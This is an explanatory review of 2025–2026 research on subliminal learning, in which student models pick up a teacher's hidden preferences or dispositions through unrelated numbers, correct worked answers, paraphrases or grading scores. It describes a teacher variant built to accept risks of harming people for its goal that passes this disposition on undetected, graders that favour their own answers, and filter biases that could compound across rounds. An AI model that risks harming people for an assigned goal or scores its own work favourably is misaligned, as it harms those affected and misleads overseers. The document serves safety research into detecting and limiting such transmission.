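Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data with no apparent connection to it. In their basic experiment, the researchers instruct a teacher to love an animal and then ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard every reply that contains anything but numbers. They then train a student that starts from the same model on the remaining replies, without the instruction. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often names the teacher's.

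The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student whose weights could all change named the cat 3% of the time, while one trained with the smallest possible adapter named it 87% of the time.

An adapter leaves the original weights W fixed and learns a correction made from two thin matrices:

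W_new = W + BA

The rank is the number of columns in B and the number of rows in A. For a 4,000 by 4,000 weight matrix, full fine-tuning can change 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter learns only 8,000. Developers often use adapters because training them takes fewer computing resources.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that subliminal learning is a by-product of low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They found the strongest effect at intermediate ranks and none with full fine-tuning. The students were also sensitive to context. One student named the wolf in 50% of its answers when the conversation began with the same standard instruction as in training, but in 13% without it. The original model's rate was 9%.

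The word "artifact" now looks too strong. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, transfer weakened steadily as rank increased, with no peak in the middle. Full fine-tuning could also transfer the preference, but it needed far more data. Nief and colleagues' finding about context is harder to dismiss, and it means that a single way of asking can miss a trait. Feng and colleagues recommend testing students with everyday requests as well as direct questions, because some students named another favourite animal but still put the teacher's in their stories.

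### How much the starting model matters

The leading explanation is that the teacher and student begin as the same network. Making a network more likely to output "cat" also slightly changes its probabilities for numbers. When another copy of the original network is trained to reproduce those numbers, an easy way to match them is to make the same internal change, which also gives the copy the preference for cats.

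Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that part of the signal lies in how often the teacher used each number. They replaced the numbers in the training sequences with random draws that kept the biased teacher's frequencies but removed any order. These sequences still produced 40–92% of the original transfer in small models from the Pythia family, but only 5–36% in the larger OLMo models.

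They also tested how much the teacher and student need to have in common. The next table covers Pythia models with 160 million weights. A student counts as affected if it preferred the animal more strongly than every comparable student of an unbiased teacher did.

| What teacher and student share | Students affected | Median gain among those affected |
|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
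| Initial random weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting model is therefore not strictly necessary, as Cloud and colleagues' results had suggested, but without one the effect is usually tiny.

Skills can pass in the same way. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher that had learned to count letters answered ordinary instructions. After training on these answers, a student from the same base model counted letters with 59.8% accuracy, about 32 points above the base model. A student from a different model family reached 9.5%, nearly the same as its control.

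These results make subliminal learning from a captioner to an image generator like DALL-E 3 unlikely, because the two are different kinds of network. It is more plausible when one captioner trains another. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested models that take both pictures and text, the kind that now write most captions. A teacher that preferred pandas supplied only numerical labels for an unrelated task, and a student from the same base model acquired part of the preference.

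A teacher can also pass on a preference by paraphrasing text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026), a teacher model that favored a certain animal paraphrased text without changing its meaning. Students trained on the paraphrases showed an increase of up to 19 percentage points in their preference for that animal, even when the text expressed dislike of it. Checking the paraphrases for unwanted opinions would not have revealed the problem.

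### Correct answers that pass on a disposition

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found that a model's willingness to risk harming people can pass to another model through ordinary training data, even between model families. They made two versions of Qwen3-32B, one more willing to accept such a risk for the sake of its assigned goal and one less willing. Both versions answered science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers to the same set of questions.

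Students built on other base models learned from one teacher or the other, and were then tested on workplace dilemmas in which achieving a goal risked hurting someone. A Qwen2.5 student with 7 billion parameters avoided the harmful option in 31% of cases after learning from the harm-accepting teacher and 59% after learning from the harm-avoiding one. For a student built on IBM's Granite model, the figures were 28% and 52%. A second pair of teachers, based on a Mistral model, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

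Much of the signal was in about 2% of the tokens, where the two teachers would have chosen different words. These were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving these tokens out of training narrowed the gap between the two Granite students from 23 points to 10, and between the two Qwen students from 28 to 20. Accuracy on the science questions hardly changed.

The correctness check worked as intended but did not affect the disposition. Any check has this limitation, because two correct solutions may teach a student different habits even when a marking program keeps false solutions out of the data.

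### Graders that favour their own work

A model that only grades a student's answers can also pass on its preferences. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues compared how language models and people judged chatbot answers. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early Claude model gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own answers, and the researchers thought their data too limited to establish a general bias.

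If a model gives higher scores to answers in its own style, it will probably also give higher scores to students that learned the style from it. Using the same model to write a student's training answers and grade the student's answers could therefore overstate how much the student has improved.

Tang and Yen tested whether a teacher could pass on its attitude to harm through scores alone. Students wrote their own answers to knowledge questions, and a teacher scored the words they had chosen. The Qwen student avoided harm in 28% of dilemmas after training with the harm-accepting teacher and in 36% after training with the harm-avoiding one. The Granite student's rates were 33% and 43%. The gaps were smaller than when the teachers wrote the answers, but these students had trained on no text from either teacher.

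### Small biases over many rounds

In a 2023 research agenda called *Supervising AIs Improving AIs*, Quintin Pope and two colleagues tentatively consider it riskier for AI systems to improve training data than training algorithms. A new network design rarely favours particular values, but a model gets most of its behaviour from its data.

They imagine a model that cleans up the data for its successor by removing texts that seem implausible. If the model is slightly biased against some group of people, it may find favourable texts about that group less plausible and remove more of them. The next model then learns from data that is more hostile to the group and removes even more of the favourable texts. The same could happen with political opinions, or with a writing style that the model considers good.

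A small bias can compound quickly. Suppose half the texts about a group are hostile, and the filter keeps hostile texts 10% more often than favourable ones. If that bias stays constant, each round multiplies the odds of a hostile text by 1.1, so the hostile share is 52% after one round, 72% after ten and 87% after twenty. The share rises faster if each model is more biased than the last, as Pope fears.

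The evidence for individual steps in this process is fairly strong. Students inherit preferences and attitudes, and *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) reports that a hidden trait became easier to detect as the student trained on more of the teacher's text. The trait's score on the study's scale rose from 2.0 with 10,000 examples to 8.5 with 60,000.

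There is much less evidence that biases compound over many rounds. The experiments on inherited preferences follow a trait from one teacher to one student. The model-collapse experiments run for many rounds, but they mainly measure lost accuracy and variety, not whether opinions grow stronger. Inheritance is also incomplete in most of these studies. A trait that loses half its strength at each step would fade unless the filtering or rewriting strengthened it again.

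### Safeguards that researchers have tested

Retaining real data is the best-supported safeguard. It limited the damage in experiments on text, faces and regression, and *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) reports that it also stabilizes networks of models trained on one another's output. A small amount can be enough for some purposes. Pope cites work at Meta in which mixing in 1% of earlier training data preserved almost all of a model's performance on earlier tasks. But the retained examples have to include rare cases, and if a model selects the examples, its biases can affect which ones are kept.

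Using several teachers dilutes the habits of each. Tang and Yen replaced some of the harm-accepting teacher's answers with answers from the unmodified model, and the student became more likely to avoid harm without a significant loss of accuracy. Choosing a teacher from a different model family from the student's greatly weakens subliminal learning from number lists, but the attitude to harm still passed through worked answers. Different models can also share the same gaps, so using varied teachers doesn't replace the need for real data.

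Source tags let developers control these mixtures. Aubin and colleagues tag every image in their dataset, about 13% of which are synthetic, but they didn't test how the synthetic images affect large-scale training. Most web text has no tags, and *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for deciding whether an unlabelled collection is contaminated. Subliminal learning depends heavily on a shared starting model, so a useful tag would name the model that produced the data, not just mark it as synthetic.

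Outside checks protect only against the faults they test for. Tang and Yen found that having another model rewrite the harm-accepting teacher's answers before training did not remove the effect. They also tried to repair students that had already learned from this teacher. Further training on pairs of better and worse answers raised the Qwen student's harm avoidance from 31% to 39%, but a student of the unmodified teacher reached 52% with the same treatment. Training on examples of safe answers instead lowered the rate to 3%.

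Developers could instead test the teacher before it produces any data, though its behaviour is an imperfect guide to what it will pass on. Tang and colleagues gave teachers a preference for bears by training them on documents that stated it. When those statements were moved from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher's preference was about as strong, but its students picked up much less of it.
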